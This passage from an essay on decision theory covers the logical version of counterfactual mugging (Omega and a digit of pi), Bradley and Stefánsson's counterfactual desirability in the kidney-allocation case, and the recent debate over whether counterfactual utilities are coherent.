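Nesov also proposed a harder version in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. Omega tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. Because this is even, it asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid if it was even. A coin could have landed the other way, but the digit is the same in every possible world, so "if the digit had been odd" is a counterpossible.

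*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a LessWrong post from 2012, gives the main argument for paying even here:

1. An AI has to write a program that will later face Omega. The "coin" is the millionth digit of pi, which the AI can't calculate but the program will be able to.
2. The AI needs to decide only whether the program should pay when asked.
3. For the AI, this is a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If it thinks that each is 50% likely, it should take the bet.
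4. So it should write a program that pays even after proving that the digit is even.

By then the digit may be as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4, yet the program must keep giving weight to worlds in which the digit is odd. The post calls this conclusion startling. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from the following year, adds that if someone offers the program an ordinary bet on the digit, it should calculate the digit and win. The program therefore needs a way to tell when to use what it can calculate and when to rely on the probabilities its less capable creator gave it.

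Probabilities for a digit of pi are harder to justify than those for a coin toss. Either result of the toss is consistent with everything known beforehand, and we can check the 50% by tossing similar coins. But the digit follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and under the usual rules of probability, anyone certain of the axioms must also be certain of everything that follows from them. Giving the digit a 50% chance therefore breaks the rules. One commenter replied that 50% is reasonable for someone who hasn't worked out the digit. That is sensible for a limited reasoner, but the probability then depends on what the reasoner hasn't yet worked out, and it is unclear why an agent should keep acting on it after learning the digit.

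A commenter on Nesov's post asked whether you would still pay if the condition were that 0 is even and, if not, what makes the 10,000th digit of pi different. An earlier self with a fast computer would have found the digit almost as obvious as the evenness of 0, and would never have wanted to bet that it was odd. Whether you should pay then depends on how good your earlier self was at arithmetic.

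It is also unclear what Omega is predicting. When the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what you would do if it were even. Nesov suggested that Omega could find the part of your program that calculates whether the digit is odd, reverse its result, and run the altered program. The commenter objected that the outcome would depend on how Omega alters the program, so the question has no objective answer. What you would do if someone *told* you that the digit was even is much clearer, because Omega only has to run your program on that message. Nesov agreed that some facts would be much harder to alter than others, such as the fact that 1 is odd, which affects a great deal of a person's thinking, but he saw this as a difference of degree.

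If Omega does alter programs, an agent that has calculated that the digit is even has to consider whether its own program is the altered one. It is then unsure of the digit, and may pay for the same reason that someone who might be a simulation would.

### When what might have been changes the value of what is

Situations that never happen can also matter without having any weight of their own. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, describe a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally. Many people would rather toss a coin than simply give the kidney to either patient. Standard expected utility theory can't represent this preference if the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", because the value of the toss is then the average of the two outcomes' values, which can't be higher than both.

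Bradley and Stefánsson instead assign values to combinations of what happens and what would have happened. Suppose "Bob gets the kidney, but Ann would have got it if the coin had landed the other way" has a value of 10, and "Bob gets the kidney and would have got it anyway" has a value of 8. If the values are the same with the names exchanged, the coin toss is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, which is more than the 8 from giving the kidney directly to either patient. When Bob wins the toss, Ann's recovery doesn't happen and isn't added to the total, but her having had a chance makes what actually happens less bad.

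Ethical actualism is the view that only what actually happens matters. The philosopher John Broome defends a view of this kind, and would include the fairness of the procedure in the description of the actual outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that we still have to explain what makes the outcome fair, and that the explanation refers to what would have happened otherwise. An ethical actualist can still want to know what would have happened, as evidence about what is actually the case. If exactly one of two boxes contains a prize, and you learn that you would have won by opening the other box, you know that yours is empty.

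Their theory allows you to pay Omega but doesn't require it. If the coin lands tails, you can compare "I lost $100, but would have got $10,000 after heads" with "I kept my $100, but would have got nothing after heads". You should pay if having had the chance to win $10,000 is worth more than $100 to you now. An updateless agent that cares equally about what happens after heads and after tails should pay even if it doesn't value having had the chance.

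Statisticians have recently had a similar debate about whether such values are coherent. A doctor may think it worse to cause a death with an experimental drug than to fail to prevent one by using the standard treatment. To score her decision, she then has to consider both what happens to the patient and what would have happened with the other treatment. In 2025 Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil objected with an example from Russian roulette. You must choose between a gun that kills with a probability of 1/6 and one that kills with a probability of 1/7. Choosing the first gun earns a full point if it spares you and the second would have killed you. Choosing the second earns only half a point in the opposite case. If the two results are independent, the expected scores are

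- 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 for the gun that kills more often, and
- 0.5 × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42 for the other.

This way of scoring therefore recommends the more dangerous gun.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that these values are strange in Russian roulette but not incoherent. The same numbers could suit a judge choosing between release and cash bail who gives more weight to the harm bail does than to the crimes it prevents. They prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, as long as they are about complete combinations of a decision and its possible outcomes. If we compare only the outcomes that actually happen, the same preferences can seem to be circular, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. Other critics had raised this problem earlier in 2026.

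The proof makes it harder to dismiss an agent as confused for caring about what might have been. But Koch and colleagues change only the values in the calculation, not the probabilities. If such an agent knows that Omega's coin landed tails, it still gives heads a probability of zero, and it will keep its $100 unless it cares enough about what it would have got if the coin had landed heads.
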